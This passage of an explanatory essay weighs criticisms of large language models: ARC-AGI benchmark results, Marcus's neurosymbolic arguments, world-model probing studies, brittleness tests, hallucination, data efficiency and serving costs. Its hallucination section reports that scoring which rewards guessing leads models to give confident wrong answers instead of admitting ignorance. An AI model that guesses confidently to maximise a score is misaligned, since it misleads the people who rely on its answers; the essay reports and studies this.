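The competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so the rise from 24 to 91 per cent in a year is as striking as anything the big companies did. The human score of 100 per cent often quoted for version 2 means only that at least two people solved at least part of each task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 tasks in the set used to score the models.

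### Games without instructions

Version 3, launched in March 2026, is closer to what Sutton asks for. It has 135 small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 per cent in May.

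For a human baseline, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. A typical person does much worse. Players won 42 per cent of attempts (145 of 342) on the 25 games with published results. Because Chollet cares about efficiency, the score also depends on how many actions a player takes. A model gets 100 per cent if it beats every level in no more actions than the median person who completed that level.

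In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on its maximum reasoning setting, the model took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games.

The result depends heavily on how the scaffold handles memory. In the standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With what the foundation calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long.

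| Model | Notes only | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7 per cent. OpenAI had already seen the effect in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported higher scores for GPT-5.6 when it kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. If a model's notes on a short game leave out so much that matters, the notes that the photographer's assistant keeps on six months of work probably leave out more.

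But better record-keeping can recover some of the loss. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on a much smaller open model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.6 per cent on the version 3 competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Faisal reports that the competition's best-paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose agent keeps a complete history of its observations and actions and searches that history with code.

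### Learning without changing the weights

Some ARC researchers instead let the weights change during the test. The foundation's review of the 2025 competition (ARC Prize) describes CompressARC, a network with no pre-training that learns from one puzzle at a time. CompressARC solved between 20 and 34 per cent of version 1 and about 4 per cent of version 2. SOAR, which trains an LLM further on records of its own attempts, reached 52 per cent on version 1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the puzzles' answers. The network scored 44 per cent on version 1 and 7 per cent on version 2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7 per cent on version 2.

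These results are remarkable for such small systems, and they support Sutton's belief that a network can learn a lot from little data without first imitating internet text. But frozen LLMs that learn in context score far higher, so a model can learn something new without changing its weights, at least on these tests.

LLMs can also now respond to surprise. In one maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra used a programming tool to write code that simulated the game. It started with navigation, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it observed. This simulation is a world model in Sutton's sense, and the agent can correct it when the game does something unexpected. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include this, since they write in a footnote to their paper that an agent may adapt by any means, including "in-context based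 on feedback from the environment".

Chollet could make a stronger reply. His formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but the version 3 score counts only actions within the game. A model may need few actions because it has become a quicker learner or because its developers trained it on thousands of similar games, and the score doesn't show which. *ARC Prize 2025* had already warned that the performance of leading models still depended on how well their training covered a subject. People also bring years of experience to the games, so a fair comparison would require measuring what each side knew beforehand, and nobody has a good way to do that.

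The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games are also short. People in the study got through about nine in 90 minutes, so each game tests roughly ten minutes of learning at human speed. An agent can do very well at that and still judge the photographer's clients no better in its sixth month than in its first. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027, but according to Faisal it will test whether models can invent new ideas, not whether they improve over months in the same job.

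## Whether knowledge absorbed from text is brittle

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, cares more about whether a model's knowledge is reliable than about how fast the model learns. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called the intelligence of neural networks "pointillistic", meaning that they get many cases right but fail on others that look much the same. In one of his examples, a prompt asked GPT-2 where someone's clothes were after they had been left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected. It answered "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but the model had failed to keep track of the situation.

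Today's models handle the frog example easily, but Marcus thinks the underlying cause of the slips is that a network has no explicit facts, rules or variables.

### Variables and records

He explains this with an experiment from 1998. A small network is trained to copy binary numbers, so that 1010 gives 1010, but all its training examples are even numbers, which end in 0. It correctly copies even numbers that were not in the training, such as 1110, but given 1111, it answers 1110. Each output digit has its own weights, and those for the last digit were trained only to produce a 0, so they do so whatever the input. A person sees that the rule is to copy, and copies the last digit too. A program containing the line y = x also copies every digit, because x is a variable that can hold any value, and the programmer defined the operation for all values instead of fitting it to examples.

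In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a July 2025 essay, Marcus asks for two more things from classical programming. The first is structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably means something different from "astronaut rides horse". The second is database-like records that distinguish one individual from others of the same kind.

He would keep neural networks, because they are good at learning from data, and combine them with symbolic methods, which are programs that work on explicit facts and rules. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI. De Smet and De Raedt (2025) point out in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* that the term covers many arrangements, some of which connect the two halves much more tightly than others.

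Symbolic methods have a poor record on their own. According to Transformer, researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Scientific American reports that Sutton still thinks "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and that LeCun calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Marcus wrote in 2020 that broader sensory input, LeCun's sort of remedy, probably wouldn't make up for the lack of explicit internal models.

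His central claim was that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Researchers have since looked for such models inside networks trained only to predict sequences.

### Boards, streets and orbits

The clearest success is the Othello network mentioned earlier. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT only on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. It can't have done this by memorising games, because Othello has far too many. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular first move, out of four possible, from the training data, the network still made legal moves in those games.

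The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's internal activity. The probes got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 25 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights. Because a probe can pick up a pattern that the network doesn't use in its predictions, the researchers also edited the activity to change the colour of one disc. The predicted moves then changed to fit the altered board, even when that position could never occur in a real game.

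A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network's internal board has a simple form when researchers read each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar features of the board, which matched the real board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

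The random play probably mattered. Any legal move was equally likely to come next, so the network could only minimise its error by working out every legal move, which takes knowledge of the whole board. Predicting taxi rides takes less knowledge, because drivers mostly take sensible routes, and a rough sense of direction helps a lot in predicting the next turn.

In the New York study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. Nearly all of the models' directions were valid. The researchers then checked whether the directions were also consistent with each other. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that works for one must work for the other. A model trained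 on shortest routes met this standard only about a tenth of the time.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions. Their method added a nonexistent street only when it could not otherwise explain a route, yet the map still contained streets running in physically impossible directions. Ordinary mistakes could not account for this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

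When the researchers forced the model to detour from its chosen route at about 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. If a route has 40 turns, the chance that it includes at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third, so the model seems to have failed on almost every route that included one. Models trained on random drives did much better, presumably because their training included the unusual positions that a detour leads to.

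*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a reply published in September, points out that a bad map reconstructed from the outputs could come from a bad internal map, or from a good one that the model uses badly, for instance by losing track of where it is. By intervening on the model's internal activity, the study found that the model contains a usable street map and navigates by it. This result is more favorable to the idea that prediction leads to understanding, but the model still gives wrong directions.

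Planetary orbits are a harder test, because a model can predict them correctly without learning the correct law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then briefly trained it further to output the force on a planet, reasoning that how a model extrapolates from a few examples reveals what it has learned. The forces it predicted fitted no sensible law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

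The model could predict the orbits without knowing about forces because there are two ways to do it. Newton's way needs only the last two positions and the acceleration a due to gravity:

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The other way, which is closer to Kepler's, is to fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the planet's past path and read off the next point. A model with access to the whole past path can do this without Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) followed up on this and found that forces did appear inside the network once the researchers changed its training in several ways, including limiting how much of the past path it could use. So a transformer can learn the deeper law, but training it to predict accurately doesn't always lead it to do so.

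*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People found the first by repeatedly picking their favourite among slightly altered images, while the second was trained in the ordinary way to match the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the first network could open and close the skull's mouth, but similar changes in the second distorted scattered parts of the picture. The researchers call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because single ideas are split into fragments and unrelated ideas are mixed together. They suspect that LLMs are organised like this, but their direct evidence comes from tiny networks that each learned one picture. Training on one picture does little to make a network represent the jaw as a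 distinct part, whereas training on thousands of skulls might.

The models that failed these tests were all small, and each was trained on only one kind of data. GPT-2 had at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. These models are therefore poor evidence about the knowledge in a leading LLM. But they show that a model can predict almost perfectly with a poor grasp of the subject, and that more varied training data helps, as defenders of the one-model bet also believe.

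### Small changes to the question

Other researchers have looked for brittleness by changing questions in ways that shouldn't matter. Three famous studies of this kind all tested models that companies have since replaced.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, then to name the celebrities from their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time but the child only 33 per cent. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The researchers called this the reversal curse. It disappeared when both names were in the prompt. The curse arises because training on a sentence that names Cruise first makes his mother's name more likely after his, but doesn't make his name more likely after hers. A database stores the pair as one record and can find it from either name, which is what Marcus means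 by records.

Developers still train models to predict the next token, so the weights of a 2026 model presumably hold many facts that are easier to retrieve in one direction than in the other. Users have less reason to notice this, because an assistant with web search can look up the name, and a model that reasons before answering can run through likely actors and recall each one's mother.

The second study, Apple's GSM-Symbolic (October 2024), took 100 school arithmetic problems and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions, as Brodsky reports in *AI's mathematical mirage*. The senior researcher, Mehrdad Farajtabar, said that changing names alone could alter results by about 10 per cent. Marcus, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, took this as confirmation that the models had no variables. A model that represents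 "a person buys n apples" abstractly should give the same answer whether the person is called Sophie or Ahmed.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, got about 95 per cent on both the original problems and the new versions. Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 percentage points, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5.

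By 2026 the leading models were proving new theorems, which they couldn't do by matching each problem to a familiar one with the names changed. The kiwi problem is harder to dismiss, because an email to an assistant is full of irrelevant details and nothing alerts the user if one of them changes the answer.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, from June 2025, caused the biggest argument. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs must be moved between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more, even when the prompt included a correct method. Marcus called the study "a knockout blow for LLMs" in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished.

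In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus went through critics' objections to the study. Software developer Simon Willison saw it as one more set of trick questions, so long that the models ran out of output tokens. Marcus accepted this explanation for 12 discs, which take 4,095 moves, but said it couldn't explain failures at 8 discs, which take only 255. Critics also found that another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, so the models had been marked down for not solving it.

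The sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looked. A solver that knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a hundred wrong will solve the five-disc puzzle 73 per cent of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 8 per cent of the time. The collapse does show that the models weren't reliable enough for long mechanical work, and Marcus fairly points out that a ten-line program never makes a mistake.

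Later work has shown two ways to fix this. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave a small LLM the method, used ordinary software to divide the work into single moves, and repeated each request until one answer was clearly ahead. This voting made the system reliable. The other fix is to let the model write a program and run it, as a coding agent normally would.

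Robots can still fail in the old way. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study from February 2026 that tested two vision-language-action models on a version of the puzzle with blocks. The better model succeeded 34 per cent of the time with three blocks, and neither could do it with four. A hybrid that used a network to recognise the blocks and a symbolic planner to choose the moves succeeded 95 per cent of the time with three blocks and 78 per cent with four, which was not in its training. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built. Its planner already contained the right kind of rules, so its advantage on a rule-based puzzle is unsurprising.

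### Rewarding a guess

The most familiar kind of unreliability is hallucination, in which a model states a falsehood fluently and confidently. Marcus says he foresaw it in 2001. He argued that a network without separate records for individuals will overgeneralise from what is true of similar individuals. If most footballers in its training text come from large cities, it will tend to name a large city as an obscure footballer's birthplace.

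Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species were seen only once, many more were probably not seen at all.

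This explains why a model doesn't know, but not why it answers anyway. For that, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20 per cent sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Developers select models that do well on these tests, so they end up selecting guessers. The proposed cure is to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

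$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, each mistake costs three points, and the model that is 20 per cent sure would lose 2.2 points on average by guessing.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The figures are percentages.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
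| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined to answer | 1 | 52 |

On the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better than the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many false answers. Although the newer model holds no more knowledge, it is much better at detecting when it lacks an answer. A large part of the problem can therefore be reduced without giving the network symbolic records.

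The incentive to guess persisted after those models. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53 per cent of the questions right, the best result at the time. In 88 per cent of the remaining cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it answered about 41 per cent of all the questions wrongly. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and the model had to answer from memory. Error rates are lower in everyday use, especially with web search. But search only helps if the model uses it when it should, and it may not do so when it is confident in a wrong answer.

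Marcus and Kalai agree more than they seem to, since both accept that a model's weights are an unreliable place to keep facts about obscure people. Marcus wants the system to keep a proper record of these facts, while Kalai would settle for one that indicates when it has no record. Most products now deal with the problem with search tools, which supply the record from outside the model.

### Work graded by hand

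Puzzles and quiz questions have short answers that are easy to mark, unlike most office work. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026). People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none of the models met it on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index. This 17-point gap is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its test scores. Marcus has long complained that good results on one task are a poor guide to results on a similar one, and this is a new example from the best models available.

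The details fit his theory less well. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Most of these look more like failures of judgement than failures to apply a rule or remember a fact. A symbolic program wouldn't obviously help, because nobody can write down a rule for identifying the important finding in a report.

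The result should not be overstated, because Epoch's tasks come from one organisation with demanding standards, and 82 per cent is a decent mark. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. This performance could be very valuable to a company that has an employee finish the model's first drafts, but it is not yet good enough to replace the employee.

### What exact programs contribute

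Marcus thinks the industry has quietly adopted his advice. The source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked in the spring, and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file at its centre, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 deep. He called this classical symbolic AI and a "massive vindication". In his view, any model that runs code relies on a symbolic system for part of its work.

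Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that symbolic methods are already central to the leading models. Solvers and proof checkers extend what a model can do when people use it and provide feedback for training. For example, a model that learns from whether its code passes tests is learning from a symbolic program.

But the definition has become very broad. Nearly all software contains if-then statements, so if a file full of them counts as symbolic, almost any product with an LLM in it is neurosymbolic. The important question is where the ability comes from. A coding agent's scaffold doesn't contain the knowledge of how to fix a bug, and a much weaker model in the same scaffold would fix far fewer bugs. On ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold can make a great difference to scores, but newer models do far better even with only their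 own notes to rely on.

Marcus has also changed his emphasis. In November 2025, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he listed among the flaws of LLMs that "they still don't work reliably with external tools". Less than six months later, he was praising a product that consists of an LLM working with external tools. He could say that Anthropic's symbolic code made the tools usable, though the models had also been trained extensively to use them.

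Both sides now agree that networks do better with exact tools than without them. Even connectionists, who think that networks can learn what they need from data, say they never denied it. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people and networks both benefit from using outside symbol systems such as programs, and can gradually learn to approximate them internally. Marcus made a stronger claim in 2020, that reliable intelligence needs explicit knowledge and rules as part of its design. The evidence so far is mostly against this claim, because the LLM itself writes the programs and proofs that the exact systems then run or check, without anyone having hand-coded rules for proving theorems.

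The two claims are hardest to separate in mathematics. When OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, said that they might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He complained that OpenAI had not described the model's design, training or failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) now reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is astonishing for open research problems. Most attempts made no progress, but that does no harm in a field where a checker can pick out the ones that succeeded.

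Marcus (2026) gave a fuller answer two days after the Riemann proof, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then listed what it had depended on. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the achievement to Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much else.

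Some of this is persuasive. Mathlib is the kind of explicit, human-made knowledge that Marcus has always asked for, and without a checker nobody could trust a proof of that length. His point about human guidance applies to Riemann but much less to the October results, most of which took a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas models of the Claude family also write software and answer email. They were also trained on general text before they were used for mathematics.

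Even where symbolic methods apply, they do not cure brittleness. Marra and colleagues, who want these methods used more, describe a driving system trained to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can satisfy that rule while classifying pedestrians as red lights, since it stops for both. If engineers reuse the system in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, it will not stop for pedestrians. The rule was correct, but the network had attached the wrong meaning to one of its symbols. Exact reasoning over many possibilities can also take an impractical amount of computation. Marcus himself says the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea" and only a starting point.

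New companies are trying to go further than adding tools to an LLM. According to Transformer, Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March to combine language models with a graph of concepts that can change after training. Its co-founder Yuan Cao thinks this is necessary for truly new ideas. In an early demonstration, its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet built like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got what looked to them, as non-experts, like a similar design.

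For most work, the practical limit is how much of it a program can check. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone correctly work out a corporate tax return. Software can check part of a tax return, much as it can check a proof, by verifying that the columns add up and that every figure matches a receipt. But it can't tell from the receipt whether a dinner in Lisbon was a business expense. An LLM has to judge that from the surrounding emails, and if it judges wrongly, those checks won't catch the error.

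## Whether the approach is wasteful

Even if an LLM correctly judges the dinner in Lisbon, it may be a wasteful way to do the accounts. When Newport calls the single large model "super inefficient", he means that it uses too much computation for the job. Other critics object to the amount of text it has to learn from, or the amount of space its knowledge takes up. The evidence is much worse for LLMs on the amount of text they need than on storage or computation.

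### A hundred million words

A child hears up to about 100 million words by age 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens processes about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times as many.

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much of this text is necessary. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, including children's books, film subtitles and transcribed conversations. Alex Warstadt and the other organisers reported that the best entries in the first year did better on the contest's tests than a model trained on trillions of words. In many of these tests, the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences, such as "the keys to the cabinet are lost" and "the keys to the cabinet is lost". So a network can learn English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

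The entrants made up for having less text by using more computation. The first winners went through their small collection hundreds of times, and in 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation. For 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Imitating childhood more closely has helped less than one might expect. Most attempts to order the text from easy to hard failed in the first year, and in 2024 no entrant who trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

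A model trained this way also has very little knowledge. It can pick the right sentence about the keys, but it can't fix a login bug or read a tax form. A 13-year-old usually can't either, and much of an LLM's training text covers things no child has learned, so the factor of 150,000 overstates the child's advantage by an unknown amount.

Amodei's reply to the comparison, described earlier, was that evolution did part of the child's training. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, over a thousand times as much. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like an LLM's knowledge in the child. It could have stored a very good design for a learner, along with some instincts about faces,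 objects and other people.

This makes the reply less reassuring. If a design that fits in 750 megabytes lets a child learn language from 100 million words, then a far more efficient way to learn exists and developers haven't found it. They have had little commercial reason to look, because one training run serves every copy, as with Waymo's cars. With 150,000 users, a model has needed no more training text per user than one child does. But copying doesn't help with subjects that little has been written about, such as how a particular firm handles disputes with suppliers.

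### Two bits per parameter

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured in 2024 how many facts a network can hold. They trained models of different sizes on biographies of large numbers of invented people, with details such as date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because they chose these details at random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birthplace picked from 200 cities contains log₂ 200, or 7.6, bits of information, and a whole biography contains about 48 bits.

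Models of many sizes and designs could hold about 2 bits of such facts per parameter. To reach that figure, a model had to meet each fact about 1,000 times in training. After only 100 meetings it held about 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made no difference to the capacity. So for a model with a trillion parameters,

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 250 \text{ gigabytes}$$

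of facts, in a file of 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

John Morris and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025 by training models on random strings of bits. The strings have no pattern to find, so a model must have memorised anything it gets right. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 gigabytes for the trillion-parameter model. Both figures can be right, since repeating a string takes less capacity than learning a fact that the model can state when asked. Spread over 20 trillion training tokens, 3.6 trillion bits is less than a fifth of a bit per token, so the model can't keep most of its text word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models began to learn general patterns once there was more text than they could memorise.

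A file four times the size of the facts in it isn't especially wasteful, since many ordinary databases are no more compact. An LLM is more expensive than a database because of how it learns and stores those facts. A database records a fact once, on a cheap disk, and reads only the entry it needs. An LLM has to be trained on a fact hundreds of times, and its parameters have to sit in fast memory, which is among the most expensive parts of a data centre. In a dense network, where every parameter takes part in every calculation, naming the capital of Kazakhstan also uses the parameters that hold unrelated facts.

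Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text also wastes capacity. When they mixed a much larger quantity of it with their biographies, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of as much as 20. Putting the name of the source in front of each useful document restored most of the lost capacity without enlarging the network, because the models then learned which sources were worth remembering.

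### A core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks most of a large model is memory that it would be better off without. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he described the typical web page in a training set as rubbish and argued that models rely too much on what they memorize from such pages. He would like to strip out most of that memory and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The core would reason well, detect gaps in its knowledge, and look up the missing facts.

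Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, suggests that how well a model reasons can depend surprisingly little on how much it remembers. Microsoft compared its percentage of correct answers with that of GPT-4o, a much larger model of the time.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 56 | 51 |
| Competition mathematics | 80 | 75 |
| Short factual questions | 3 | 39 |

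Phi-4 is nearly useless as a source of facts, yet it is slightly better at problems that take several steps. Older evidence also supports the part of the idea that involves looking facts up. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind gave a language model a searchable store of 2 trillion tokens, and the model predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

The core would have the same difficulty as the photographer's assistant, which could retrieve a fact only if it detected a need to look it up. If the dinner in Lisbon was in the second week of November, an assistant that has stored the fact that a large technology conference is held there then will infer that the trip may have been for business. Nothing on the receipt would prompt a core without that fact to search. Karpathy partly allows for this, since he would leave the core a basic curriculum and remove only the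 obscure material. But nobody has shown where the basic curriculum ends, and a billion parameters may be far too few for it.

### A large network that mostly rests

Developers have a way to keep the knowledge without paying for all of it at every token. In a mixture of experts, they replace each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and add a small network called a router. For each token the router scores the experts, and the software runs only the k with the highest scores. If x is the token's list of numbers, E_i is an expert and g_i is the weight the router gives it, the output is

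$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on any one token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Each active parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so Kimi K2 needs about 64 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need about 2 trillion.

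In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a mixture of 32 experts held about three-quarters as many facts as a dense network of the same total size, but used only 9 per cent of its parameters on each token. This is a very good trade, and it answers much of the complaint about soap operas. Despite their name, the experts do not appear to specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. When the French company Mistral examined which experts its Mixtral model used for different kinds of text, it found no obvious division by topic.

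All the experts still have to be in memory, because any of them might be used for the next token. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, blames generative AI for a worldwide shortage of computer memory that has driven up the price of computers. In his July essay, *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster*, he argues that the technology is poorly engineered and "does not scale".

He is right that LLMs lack an advantage most software has. Once a company has written a spreadsheet program, another user costs it almost nothing, whereas every token an LLM produces takes billions of operations. But serving many people at once is much cheaper per person than serving one. A dense model of a trillion parameters fills eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which take about 26 milliseconds to read the whole model from memory. If each reading produces one token per user, a single user gets 38 tokens a second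 and occupies all eight chips, while a hundred users sharing each reading get nearly 3,800 tokens a second between them. Sharing has limits, since each conversation needs some memory of its own, but it still makes a few heavily used models more efficient than many lightly used ones. The advantage is greater for a mixture of experts, because having many users keeps all the experts in use.

### Cheaper tokens and more of them

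The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge exam cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices for a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. The computation needed for a given score has fallen more slowly. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that it halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of eight over two years.

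The price of the best model, by contrast, has fallen and then risen. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra this September. The critics LeCun and Marcus can therefore both be right. LeCun complained in June that prices were going up, and Marcus wrote in November that they had come down.

Models also use far more tokens than they did. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the answers of reasoning models to test questions were getting about five times longer each year. Agents add to this, because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose a coding agent takes 20 steps, each of which adds 5,000 tokens to the history. The finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has taken in

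$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 1{,}050{,}000$$

tokens along the way. Providers reduce the cost by saving the calculations for the part of the history that hasn't changed, and they usually charge much less for it.

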